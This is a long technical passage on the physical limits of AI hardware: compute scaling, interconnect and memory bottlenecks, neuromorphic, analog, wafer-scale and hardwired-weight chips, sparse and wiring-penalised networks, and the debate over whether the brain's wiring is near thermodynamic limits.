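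The largest runs have roughly kept to this trend. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, and lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known run. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Four- to fivefold annual growth from 5 × 10^25 would give between 8 × 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^27 after two years. If the figure for Astra is right, the gap is now a little over 20-fold, and fivefold annual growth would close it in late 2028.

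Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. That is at least 200 times below the limit. The other models may have used more, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). He guesses that a run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

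Communication does not seem to have kept these models small. Radar Digital writes that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms, which lets developers get more out of the same computing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies spending much of their computing on experiments to find the best training method before starting a long run. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

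The supply of chips may also slow growth before the links do. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, it could perform about 2 × 10^27 operations in three months, a tenth of the 2 × 10^28 limit. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If the largest runs grew at that rate, they would not reach the limit until about 2030. Renting enough H100s for a run of that size would cost around $50 billion at the 2024 price of $3.50 an hour.

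Communication already slows training somewhat at today's scale, though. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training used 43% of the peak arithmetic speed of 8,192 H100s, and 41% of that of 16,384 H100s with the same batch size. This small drop is consistent with a run far below the communication limit. Most of the unused 57% has causes other than communication, since even a single GPU does not sustain its peak speed.

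### What has changed since the forecast

Manufacturers now link more chips tightly together, with Nvidia's NVL72 connecting 72 GPUs through NVLink instead of 8. The simple formula treats each group as one accelerator, and its limit grows with the square of the group's size, so a group nine times larger would raise the limit 81-fold. This estimate is too high because the formula ignores delays and bottlenecks inside the group. In the simulation, even connecting all GPUs at NVLink speed raised the limit only 20-fold. Newer GPUs are also faster at arithmetic, which lowers the limit unless the links between groups keep pace.

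Nvidia has also announced network switches with optical links built into the chip package. These save energy and make it easier to add bandwidth, but they can't shorten the time light takes to cross a building.

DeepSeek adapted its model to the network instead. It trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower NVLink that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Each token uses eight experts per layer, which could sit in eight different servers. DeepSeek restricted them to four servers, so a token crosses the slow network at most four times per layer and reaches the remaining experts through NVLink. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that managing communication occupied up to 20 of each GPU's 132 processor cores during training, and recommends that chip makers add separate circuits for this work.

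Other researchers have tried to synchronise less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of accelerators trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The groups then average their changes and continue from the result. With eight groups, the method matched ordinary training in the published tests while communicating 500 times less. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, exchanges one part of the weights at a time while training continues, so the links don't have to carry everything at once.

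The saving matters most between distant data centres. With ordinary data parallelism, each site training our 100-billion-weight model would receive up to 400 gigabytes every 15 seconds, or about 26 gigabytes per second. If the sites synchronised every 500 steps, the average would fall to about 50 megabytes per second.

DiLoCo does less to ease the two limits, because each copy of the model still has to go through its layers in order and each group of chips still needs fast links for tensor parallelism. The method moves the latency wall only if many groups can learn from different text at the same time without wasting much of it, which is the same question as how large a batch can usefully get. Epoch AI's claim that runs beyond the wall are impossible excludes such methods, since its calculation assumes that every step starts from fully updated weights.

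Reinforcement learning changes the kind of communication that training needs. In this second stage of training, the model writes many answers to a problem, and a program or another model scores them. The developer then adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Reinforcement learning can improve a model greatly without a larger first stage. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

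Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating answers. Servers can generate different answers without exchanging data with each other and need only an occasional fresh copy of the weights. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's bandwidth limit therefore does not apply to this part, where memory bandwidth usually matters more.

But writing an answer also takes many sequential steps. At 80 tokens per second, an answer of 100,000 tokens takes 21 minutes. If every weight update had to wait for new answers of that length, a three-month run would have time for only about 6,200 updates, however many accelerators it used. Developers can avoid some of the waiting by training on answers from a slightly older version of the model, though these answers become less useful as the weights change. Faster generation would also help.

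## Chips and networks designed to move data less

In a brain, every connection has its own physical path, and the synapse at its end stores the connection's strength. A conventional accelerator has far fewer wires than its model has weights. Each wire can carry about a billion signals per second, and the chip moves weights to the arithmetic circuits as needed.

Many signals can share one chip wire because electronics is so fast. If a cortical neuron fires four times per second, one wire could carry the impulses of 250 million axons in turn, a billion impulses per second. But the source of a signal can't be identified from a shared wire alone, so the chip has to send an address with each signal, which takes 20 bits for a million possible senders, or send signals on a fixed timetable. Signals may also have to queue. Dedicated wires avoid addresses and queues, but they take up space even when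 idle, and axons use energy even when silent.

A model that connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next does not need hardware with equally dense wiring. A TPU's grid of multipliers, which has wires only between neighbours, can process a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs in about 1,600 blocks. The very high Rent exponents that Partzsch and Schüffny found in model networks are therefore a problem only for hardware that gives each connection its own wire. But because the blocks share one grid, all 100 million weights have to be moved to it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, trace this way of building accelerators to a 2014 design named DianNao.

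It is unclear how much of the brain's efficiency comes from its dedicated wiring. Scheffer (2021), in *Physical Design of Biological Systems*, notes that the neuron serves as logic, wiring and memory at once, and that the average fly neuron has 143 outgoing connections. But he also notes that nervous systems use voltage swings of about 80 millivolts, while chips need about 800. Since the energy of a signal grows with the square of the voltage, the lower voltage alone could cut that energy by a factor of 100, but would reduce speed. Scheffer leaves open whether computers need neuron-like designs, and whether biology uses them out of convenience or necessity.

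A chip with a separate path for each connection would also be large. In *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V*, Shainline, Chiles and colleagues (2018) designed one on paper, with superconducting circuits as neurons and light guides as connections. Light guides have no capacitance, so one neuron can signal thousands of others without the energy needed to charge long wires. But optical parts can hardly be smaller than a wavelength of light, and one square centimetre fits only 8,100 neurons and 330,430 connections. The network's Rent exponent is 0.99, compared with about 0.75 in brains and chips, and Shainline and colleagues acknowledge that it has somewhat more long-range wiring than it needs.

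### Impulses as packets

Neuromorphic chips combine the two arrangements. They store weights beside the circuits that act as neurons, as a brain does, but the neurons share the long wires. The chip sends a small packet with an address through a network of routers only when a neuron fires.

IBM's TrueNorth, which Merolla and colleagues described in 2014, has 4,096 cores with 256 neurons each. A neuron can send packets to only one core, where each packet can reach up to 256 neurons through a local grid of wires. One long-distance message can therefore serve many connections, much like an axon that branches only near its targets. The chip has a million neurons and 256 million synapses, and it used 63 milliwatts to detect people and vehicles in video. The design gave up precision to save power, storing a single bit per synapse.

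Energy figures for Intel's Loihi chip show when this approach saves energy. *Loihi* (Davies et al., 2018) reports that moving an impulse from one group of cores to the next takes 3 to 4 picojoules, and processing it at one synapse takes at least 23.6. On an A100 GPU, the multiplication and addition for one weight take about 1.4 picojoules, and reading a two-byte weight from off-chip memory takes about 210. A synaptic event on Loihi uses about 17 times as much energy as the GPU's arithmetic, but only a ninth as much as reading a weight from off-chip memory. The comparison is rough because Loihi uses older transistors and numbers with fewer bits. If many users share each read on the GPU, Loihi uses less energy only when most of its neurons are silent.

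Davies and colleagues surveyed results on Loihi in 2021 and found little or no advantage for ordinary deep networks, in which a large share of the units are active for every input. They found large advantages for some recurrent networks whose neurons fire rarely. Neuromorphic chips are also well suited to cameras that report only changes in a scene. In *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, Riaz describes a commercial processor for low-power cameras and sensors, and expects neuromorphic chips to work alongside GPUs rather than replace them.

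### Keeping the whole model on the chip

IBM's later chip, NorthPole, keeps the local memory but doesn't use impulses. It has 256 cores that do ordinary low-precision arithmetic, with 224 megabytes of memory spread among them. Once a network is loaded, the chip reads no weights from outside itself. In *Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time*, Modha and colleagues (2023) tested it on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU from the same 12-nanometre generation, with 1/22 of the delay.

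Language models need more memory than one NorthPole chip has. Appuswamy and colleagues (2024) divided a model with 3 billion weights among 16 chips and produced each token in under a millisecond. Each chip's 224 megabytes can hold 448 million weights at four bits per weight. A model with a trillion weights would therefore need more than 2,200 chips, without counting the memory for records of earlier tokens.

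Cerebras makes the chip larger instead. Its WSE-3 is a single chip cut from a whole wafer, 57 times the size of an H100, with 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of memory. Willison (2024) reported that Cerebras ran the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights at 1,800 tokens per second and the version with 70 billion at 450. At two bytes per weight, the larger version needs 140 gigabytes, so it has to span four wafers.

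These speeds suggest that memory bandwidth is no longer the limit. Cerebras lists a total bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second, enough to read the smaller model's 16 gigabytes 1.3 million times per second. The actual speed was less than a five-hundredth of that. The main limit is now probably latency from running the layers one after another and passing activations between cores.

Liu and colleagues note that reading a weight from on-chip memory still takes several times as much energy as the arithmetic. This memory is also bulky, so a wafer holds less than a third as much data as the memory stacks beside one H200.

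### Arithmetic inside the memory, or underneath it

A memory cell can multiply an input by a weight if it stores the weight as an electrical conductance. The chip applies a voltage that represents the input, and the current through the cell is the voltage times the conductance. When many cells feed the same wire, their currents add up. A grid of cells can therefore multiply a matrix by a list of inputs in one step, without moving any weights.

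*An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio et al., 2023) describes an analog chip built at IBM with 35 million memory cells. The chip performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt, or about 0.08 picojoules per operation. The H100 uses 0.52 picojoules per operation for arithmetic alone. A speech-recognition network with 45 million weights made slightly more errors running on five of the analog chips than in software.

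Analog currents are noisy and the conductances drift over time, so the method suits networks that tolerate low precision. The chip also has to convert each result into a digital number before sending it on. Liu and colleagues cite the overhead of these conversions as a main weakness of computing in memory. Capacity is also limited, because each cell holds at most one weight and cannot be reused for another layer without slow rewriting.

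Stacking ordinary memory directly on the arithmetic chip is a less radical step. Memory on top can connect across the chip's whole face instead of only along its edge, so bandwidth can keep pace with arithmetic capacity as chips get larger.

The obstacle to stacking memory on top of a GPU is that the GPU's heat has to escape through the memory. Memory cells lose their charge faster when they are hot, so the chip has to refresh them more often. In 2025 the Belgian research institute imec simulated this arrangement and found a peak temperature of about 140 °C, compared with about 70 °C when the memory sits beside the GPU, as it usually does. Design changes lowered the stacked version's peak to about 70 °C, but one of them, halving the GPU's clock speed, made AI training steps 28% slower.

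### Weights built into the circuit

If a model never changes, the chip does not need to read its weights. The Canadian company Taalas built a chip on this principle, the HC1, which can run only the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) outlines the design, most of which Taalas keeps secret. A single transistor stores a four-bit weight and takes part in multiplying by it. A separate rewritable memory holds the records of earlier tokens and small adjustments to the model. The chip draws about 200 watts and has an area of 815 square millimetres, which gives it about a billion connections per square centimetre, 3,000 times as many as in Shainline and colleagues' optical design.

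*The path to ubiquitous AI*, by Taalas founder Bajic, reports 17,000 tokens per second for one user. For the same model, kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* lists about 2,000 on Cerebras and 600 on chips from Groq, another company that relies on on-chip memory. Taalas measured its own speed, and kaitchup worked for Taalas as a contractor, but anyone can try the chip through a public demo.

If the HC1 serves one user at a time, it uses about 12 millijoules per token. By the H100 figures given earlier, the arithmetic for 8 billion weights takes about 8 millijoules per token, and reading the weights at one byte each takes about 740. Fixing the weights in the chip therefore cuts the energy per token by a factor of about 60 for a single user. With 100 users sharing each read, the H100's total falls to about 16 millijoules per token, leaving out its idle power and the records of earlier tokens. Batching can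 therefore save much of this energy too, but it cannot give any single user 17,000 tokens per second.

Taalas stored the HC1's weights in three and six bits, which both Bajic and kaitchup acknowledge made the model's answers worse. The second generation, HC2, uses a standard four-bit format and should hold 20 billion weights per chip. A model with a trillion weights would need 50 chips, but slow links between them could be enough. If the model passes 7,000 two-byte activations from one chip to the next for each token, each link carries only 0.24 gigabytes per second at 17,000 tokens per second.

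Liu and colleagues propose a chip that stores weights in its wires, which they liken to axons and dendrites. A four-bit weight has only 16 possible values. For every output, the chip therefore has 16 regions, one per value, and each input's wire runs to the region that matches its weight. The region adds up its inputs and multiplies the sum once:

a × x₁ + a × x₂ + … + a × xₙ = a × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

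For OpenAI's open model GPT-oss 120B, this replaces 2,880 multiplications per output with 16. In a test layout, the circuit took up slightly less area than the memory needed just to store the same weights.

Storing the weights in the wires also makes the chips cheaper to design. A factory prints each layer of a chip through a photomask, a kind of stencil. Liu and colleagues estimate that building the weights into transistors would require more than 200 different sets of masks, costing $6 billion. With the weights in a few upper layers of metal, all 16 chips could share 60 of their 70 masks, which would lower the cost of the masks to $65 million. The first design would cost $184 million in total, and each new set of weights for the same architecture would cost another $44 million.

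Nobody has built this chip. In simulation, the 16 chips produce about 250,000 tokens per second, which Liu and colleagues report as 5,555 times the speed of an H100. That ratio greatly overstates the advantage, because it compares a system handling up to 216 conversations at once with an H100 producing 45 tokens per second. GPT-oss uses about 5 billion weights per token, so even at two bytes each, an H100 has enough memory bandwidth to generate more than 300 tokens per second for a single user, and far more in total for a large batch.

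In the simulated power budget, the circuits that contain the weights use only 25% of the power. The on-chip buffer for earlier tokens and activations uses 28%, the connection to external memory 20%, and the links between chips 16%. Storing and moving data other than the weights therefore uses nearly two thirds of the power, even though every weight is fixed in place.

A synapse stays in place like these fixed weights, but it can also be adjusted. Making a chip's weights adjustable takes a lot of circuitry. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) compares the two designs for a small superconducting image generator. A chip that can load new weights needs 6.8 to 11 times as much logic as one with fixed weights, plus storage for the weights.

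Taalas limits the problem by changing only two layers of metal for each new model. It says that going from a model's weights to working cards takes about two months. Making a fixed-weight chip is still a bet that enough people will want the same model for long enough, and AMD has partly made that bet. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) reports that AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on November 17, 2026, for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on later conditions. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that AMD plans to use the chips alongside its GPUs.

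### Training networks to keep their wires short

Chip designers usually treat the network as fixed. Some neuroscientists have instead assigned artificial units positions in space and penalized long connections during training, to see whether brain-like structure emerges.

Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023), in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings*, placed 100 units in a three-dimensional box. The units formed a recurrent network, in which signals can return to units they have already passed. It had to remember the location of a goal and then choose which of two directions led towards it. Training minimised

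task error + γ × Σ |w_ij| × d_ij × c_ij

where w_ij is the weight between units i and j, and d_ij is their distance. The factor c_ij measures how easily signals get from one to the other over all possible routes, and γ sets the size of the charge.

Achterberg and colleagues trained 1,000 of these networks and 1,000 others with a penalty on the weights alone. The spatial networks developed more distinct modules, and units that carried similar information ended up close together. Their units also tended to be less active. The comparison covered only networks that solved at least 90% of the trials, so it shows that short wiring is compatible with good performance on an easy task, but it doesn't rule out some loss of performance. Because of the third factor, we cannot attribute the structure to distance alone.

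In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) trained small networks while penalising each weight in proportion to the length of its connection. As in the component placement problem, they also swapped the positions of units from time to time if that shortened the wiring. The networks split into visible modules for different parts of a task. The method was meant to make networks easier to understand, not more efficient to run.

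Larger topographic models mostly use a different penalty. In *A unifying framework for functional organization in early and higher ventral visual cortex*, Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024) assigned positions to the units of an image-recognition network and added a spatial term to its training that favoured similar responses in neighbouring units. The early layers developed smooth maps of edge orientation, and the later ones developed patches that responded most to faces or places, as in the visual cortex. Connecting the model's layers would also take less wire than in a model trained without the spatial term, but the model was somewhat less accurate at recognising objects.

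TopoLM, which Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues published in 2025, applies the same idea to language. The model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2 and arranges the 784 units of each layer on a 28-by-28 grid. It developed clusters for nouns and verbs similar to those in brain scans. On a test of grammar, TopoLM scored 0.71, compared with 0.76 for the same model without the spatial term. On a set of language-understanding tasks, it scored 0.68, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary model. The effect on accuracy seems small and mixed at this size, and these results are weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

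TopoLM does not remove any connections, and its penalty does not measure wire length. Grouping similar units together would shorten wires only if those units also exchange the most signals. On a GPU, short connections save nothing in any of these networks, because the units' positions exist only in the training formula. A chip would benefit only if its layout followed those positions.

### Keeping a fraction of the connections

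Leaving connections out should help on any hardware, since a missing weight needs neither storage nor arithmetic. Carlo Vittorio Cannistraci's group at Tsinghua University starts with a sparse network and, at intervals during training, removes the weakest connections and adds new ones based on the pattern of existing links. Zhang, Cannistraci and colleagues (2025) report that in two machine-translation tests, networks with 5% of the possible connections outperformed fully connected ones. For general language modelling they kept 30%, so how many connections can be left out depends on the task.

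Cannistraci does not expect this to reduce power use by 95%. He explained to 程 (2026), in *人工智能越“聪明”，就越需要算力吗？*, that today's common hardware was not designed for networks with changing connections.

Recording which connections remain uses up part of the saving. A full matrix needs no such record, because each weight's place in memory shows what it connects. If 5% of the connections remain, in random places, the most compact code needs 5.7 bits per connection to record its position, which is more than a four-bit weight itself takes. With four-bit weights, the data to read therefore falls to 12% of the original, not 5%. A simpler code, with one bit for every possible connection, reduces it only to 30%. A brain needs no separate record, because the path of each axon determines what it connects.

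Sparse weights help the arithmetic even less. Matrix units process weights in blocks, and a chip can skip a block only if all its weights are zero. If 5% of the weights are nonzero and randomly placed, 96% of 8-by-8 blocks contain at least one of them. Nvidia's GPUs have a faster mode for sparse weights, but it requires two zeros in every group of four and at most doubles the speed of arithmetic. Sparse weights also don't shrink the records of earlier tokens.

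Hardware with dedicated wires depends on sparse networks and could make better use of them. Each unit in Extropic's Z1 chip, for example, has only 16 adjustable connections. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) introduces language-model designs sparse enough to fit the chip. The company itself projects that these designs will be over 100 times as energy-efficient as GPUs.

### What leading models use

Frontier models already use one kind of sparsity, the mixture of experts. GPT-oss, for example, uses 4 of its 128 experts per layer for each token. Each expert is a large, dense block of weights, so the chip needs only a few bits to identify it and can run it at full speed. This avoids most of the overhead of scattered connections, but the choice of experts does not depend on the distance between units. No leading developer is known to have trained a frontier model with a penalty for wire length, or with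 scattered connections as sparse as Cannistraci's.

Chips with large on-chip memories have come closest to running frontier models. Since February 2026, OpenAI has offered GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small, fast version of one of its coding models, on Cerebras wafers. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion and, according to SiliconANGLE, unveiled a chip in March 2026 that uses it to run models. Neuromorphic and analog chips have no known role in running frontier models. Taalas planned to put a frontier model on its HC2 chips in the winter of 2026, which would be the first test of fixed weights at that scale.

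## Is the brain's wiring close to a physical limit?

How much further engineers can cut the energy used to move data depends partly on whether physics sets a minimum energy for sending a bit along a wire. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, that such a minimum exists, at least for ordinary computers. He calculates that the brain's wiring is within about a factor of ten of it. Several readers with a background in physics disputed his derivation in 2023, and their case is strong. Better evidence supports a different limit, set by noise in thin axons.

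### One bit-energy per nanometre

Cannell starts from the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit. It equals kT × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 0.018 electronvolts (eV), or 3 × 10^−21 joules. A bit that holds only this much energy is useless, because thermal noise flips it about half the time. By Cannell's figures, the error rate falls to 1% at 0.1 eV, and a whole GPU would make about two errors a month at 1 eV.

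He then divides the wire into the shortest segments that could work as electronic parts. For their length he uses the quantum wavelength of an electron, which is about 1 nanometre at 1 eV. Each segment loses its previous state when it takes on a bit from its neighbour, so he counts one bit-energy per segment for every bit that passes. The wire therefore needs about 1 eV per bit per nanometre. An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^−19 joules and a millimetre has a million nanometres, which gives 160 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Cannell rounds this to 100, and allows 10 for less reliable signals at 0.1 eV. Real chip wires use about 25 femtojoules, which is within this range.

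For the brain, he multiplies the energy by about a billion metres of axons and dendrites (10^18 nanometres) and an average of 10 bits per second:

10^18 nm × 10^−19 joules per bit per nm × 10 bits per second = 1 watt

With 0.1 eV per segment, the result is 0.1 watts. An axon length of 1 million kilometres is plausible, because 250 cubic centimetres of gray matter would hold that much at the density Chklovskii and Stevens report, 4 kilometres per cubic millimetre. The human cortex has about twice that volume of gray matter.

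Levy and Calvert's figure of 3.5 watts for communication in the cortex is 3.5 times the higher estimate and 35 times the lower one, so it is within a factor of ten only if axons need the more reliable signals. The gap also depends on the data rate. If the average neuron fires once per second and each impulse carries 3 bits, the higher estimate drops to 0.3 watts and the gap grows to about 12-fold.

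Cannell acknowledges that the calculation also takes the wiring's length as given. A brain with a tenth of the radius would have wires a tenth as long and need a tenth of the energy to send signals along them. He argues that such a brain would get too hot, because it would have only a hundredth of the surface area. But his temperature calculation assumes that the brain loses its heat by radiation. A reader commenting on a later critique objected that blood carries the heat away, and that a machine could use a much colder coolant.

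### Why the limit would matter for AI

If the brain used a million times more energy than physics requires, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after AI matched the brain. An AI that helped design its own chips might make those gains much faster. If the brain is already near the limit, matching it uses up most of the possible improvement. In 2023 Cannell used this argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects AI to overtake humans very suddenly and who had estimated that the brain uses about a million times more energy than the physical minimum.

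The wire energy also gives Cannell a reason to expect brain-like hardware. He puts a brain-sized network at 10^15 bits of weights, and the memory of a large GPU at about 3 centimetres from its arithmetic circuits. Reading all the weights once then takes 3,000 joules, and doing so 100 times per second takes 300 kilowatts. The brain sends only the neurons' signals over such distances, which is about 10,000 times less data. (This is for a single user, without batching.)

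Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, doubts that any of this matters much for AI. In the discussion of *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023), a public call for technical reviews of the essay, he considered a machine with human abilities that uses 1,000 times the brain's power, or about 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, far less than a minimum wage. Cannell replied that the world's entire power supply, which he puts at under 5 terawatts, could run only 250 million such machines. Both expect chips to run short before electricity does. A limit on wire energy would therefore restrict the number of such machines more than the abilities of each one.

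### Erasing a bit and moving it

DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, objects that the Landauer limit applies to erasing a bit, not to moving one. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using more energy, and one could recover the energy that set it moving.

The same post disputes the extra energy counted for reliability. A bit may need 1 eV to withstand noise, but a computer does not have to turn all of that energy into heat when it erases the bit. In principle, it could recover most of the energy and lose only about 0.02 eV. The physicist Michael Frank makes this point in the paper that Cannell cites for the higher figure.

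Cannell answered that his limit covers only irreversible computers, which include brains and all of today's processors. Recovering the energy stored on a chip wire requires a reversible computer, one that never discards the information it would need to run backwards. Cannell doubted such machines could be practical at room temperature, because they are slow or large and let errors build up. He added that 0.02 eV per erasure is enough only if the erasure takes almost forever or fails half the time. DaemonicSigil accepted about 1 eV for current technology, but not as a limit on future machines.

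Links that use light or superconductors also escape the limit, as Cannell notes in his essay. He considers them impractical for short connections on a chip, because light has a wavelength about 1,000 times longer than the electron's and superconductors need cooling. DaemonicSigil points out that some superconductors work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and that these are engineering objections. Better designs can overcome engineering obstacles, but not the laws of thermodynamics.

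Another reader complained that "near thermodynamic limits" suggests far more than "near the limits of machines that we know how to build". Cannell called this fair and said he should at least write "limits for conventional computation". He later also regretted calling his wire energy "fundamental".

### Capacitance explains the same numbers

The derivation fails even if the claim is restricted to irreversible computers, because ordinary metal wires are irreversible and still do not behave like chains of one-nanometre switches. *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (Byrnes, 2023) describes a wire 0.1 millimetres long whose voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. A signal crosses the wire in about a hundredth of that time, so the voltage rises everywhere at once, and no segment holds an old bit for its neighbour to overwrite.

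The wire must be charged, and the energy this takes depends on its capacitance and the voltage. With a capacitance of about 0.09 picofarads per millimetre and 0.5 volts, Byrnes's formula gives 11 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. This is also within Cannell's range, so the good fit between that range and real chips does not favour Cannell's model over Byrnes's.

Cannell's model implies a capacitance of one electron charge per volt for every 1.23 nanometres, or 0.13 picofarads per millimetre. A reader who treated chip wires as simple coaxial cables had arrived at the same value, and Cannell thought the agreement was too close to be chance. But the two models' energy estimates match only near 1 volt. At a tenth of the voltage, the coaxial-cable estimate falls to a hundredth, while Cannell's falls only to a tenth.

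Another reader of the essay imagined replacing the salty fluid inside a myelinated axon with a much thinner copper core and filling the freed space with insulation, to lower the axon's capacitance. He calculated that an impulse would then need about a twelfth of the energy. Cannell replied that the material makes no difference this close to the Landauer limit, but he was assuming that the brain's wiring is close to that limit, which is the point in dispute.

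The idea of one bit-energy per segment comes from papers by Ralph Cavin, Victor Zhirnov and colleagues about the densest chips that could work. In the comments on Byrnes's article, a reader explained that the papers' calculation concerns a switch whose output must reach about four other switches. The more wire between the switches, the more electrons it takes to make it likely that there is one at each input. For longer wires, the same papers use the ordinary capacitance formula.

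Chips use far more energy than noise on the wire requires because a transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably. Byrnes estimates that a signal of 0.7 millivolts would stand out clearly from the noise. Since energy grows with the square of the voltage, chips use roughly 500,000 times more than the wires need. To save that energy, engineers would need switches that respond to about a millivolt, or a tiny voltage converter at every transistor. Byrnes lists several laboratory approaches, such as mechanical relays whose moving arm carries hundreds of electron charges, but he does not expect any of them in commercial chips soon. His forecast for the next few generations of chips is therefore similar to Cannell's.

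The clearest counterexample is an ordinary copper coaxial cable at room temperature. Ege Erdil suggested checking the bound against a long cable, and a reader called spxtr did so. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) reprints the result. If 1 watt enters 100 metres of a good coaxial cable at 5 gigahertz, about 0.9 watts turn into heat on the way. In theory the cable can carry 160 gigabits per second, so it dissipates 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, nearly 200 times less than the bottom of Cannell's range.

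Cannell replied that larger wires can easily use less energy but take up more space, so the real limit is a trade-off between space and energy. This is reasonable for both brains and chips, which have to pack their wires tightly. But a trade-off doesn't set a fixed energy per nanometre, and without one the estimate of 0.1 to 1 watt is not a minimum for the brain.

Gietelink Oldenziel gave prizes of $150 each to Erdil, spxtr, DaemonicSigil and Byrnes. He once gave a talk supporting Cannell's view but now thinks the model of the wire is probably invalid. He describes himself as a layman and judged the arguments on novelty rather than correctness, so his opinion is weaker evidence than the cable.

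### Near one limit and 10^8 times above another

Levy and Calvert also report that a neuron's computation uses about 10^8 times the lowest possible energy. They and Cannell could both be right about the same brain, despite the apparent contradiction, because they compare different things with different ideals.

Levy and Calvert's ideal is the Landauer limit for each bit a neuron computes. A rough calculation gives a similar gap. If 10 billion neurons share 0.1 watts and each produces 10 bits per second, every bit takes 10^−12 joules, or about 3 × 10^8 times the limit.

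Cannell's ideal allows far more energy, because it counts 1 eV per bit for every nanometre of wire. One millimetre is a million nanometres, and 1 eV is 56 times the Landauer limit, so a brain that exactly met his standard would still use 56 million times the Landauer limit to send one bit one millimetre.

The same gap appears at the synapse. One participant in the prize discussion asked how a brain could be near any limit when each impulse releases some 10,000 transmitter molecules and moves thousands of ions, all irreversibly. An ion that crosses 70 millivolts releases about 0.07 eV, so 10,000 ions release some 40,000 times the Landauer limit. Cannell answered that a synapse doesn't only pass on one bit, but also stores a connection strength and multiplies the signal by it. He estimates that an analog device needs about 100,000 charge carriers to do this with 8-bit precision. DaemonicSigil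 objected that physics doesn't require the multiplication to be analog. Erasing both 8-bit inputs of a digital multiplication takes at least 0.32 eV, compared with about 6,000 eV for Cannell's analog device.

There is also a sound way to derive limits that lie far above Landauer's. Bryant and Machta (2022), in *Physical constraints in intracellular signaling*, agree that moving information has no fundamental energy cost, but ask what it costs a cell, which has to signal through noisy salt water with molecules a few nanometres wide. For an electrical signal between two ion channels on a flat membrane, they find a minimum per bit of

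C = π × ln 2 × r² / (σ₁ × σ₂)

in units of kT, where r is the distance and σ₁ and σ₂ are the sizes of the sender and the receiver. If both are 10 nanometres wide and 1 micrometre apart, a bit takes at least 20,000 kT. A chemical signal that diffuses over the same distance takes about 10,000 kT.

Unlike Cannell's estimate, this limit rises with the square of the distance, and beyond a range that depends on the signal's frequency, it rises exponentially. Bryant and Machta do not cover nerve impulses, which avoid this steep rise because channels all along the axon regenerate the signal. Their result still shows that a cell's energy use can be many thousands of times the Landauer limit even when the cell has no means of reducing it.

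### How thin an axon can be

The most relevant limit of this kind for an axon is how thin it can be. Thinner axons save energy and space, but ion channels open and close at random, and voltage only changes the odds. In an axon of normal thickness, one stray opening has no serious effect. If axons were much thinner, a single channel could often set off a false impulse, as Castelvecchi explains in *Faster, Smaller, Better*.

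*Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007) simulated the random behaviour of ion channels in axons modelled on those of squid and rodent cortex. False impulses became exponentially more frequent as the diameter shrank, and below 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres they made communication impossible. Axons wider than 0.5 micrometres were reliable.

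Many real axons are only slightly thicker than the minimum. Faisal and Laughlin give average diameters of 0.2 micrometres for the parallel fibres of the cerebellum and 0.3 for the local branches of cortical axons. Shrinking a cortical branch from 0.3 to 0.1 micrometres would cut its volume to a ninth and its membrane area to a third, which would also cut its energy per impulse to roughly a third. Impulses would travel about 40% more slowly. The brain's finest wires therefore use perhaps two or three times the energy of the thinnest ones that could work. Cannell reached a similar conclusion for a quite different reason. This estimate applies only to wires that use ion channels, and thick myelinated axons are far from the limit.

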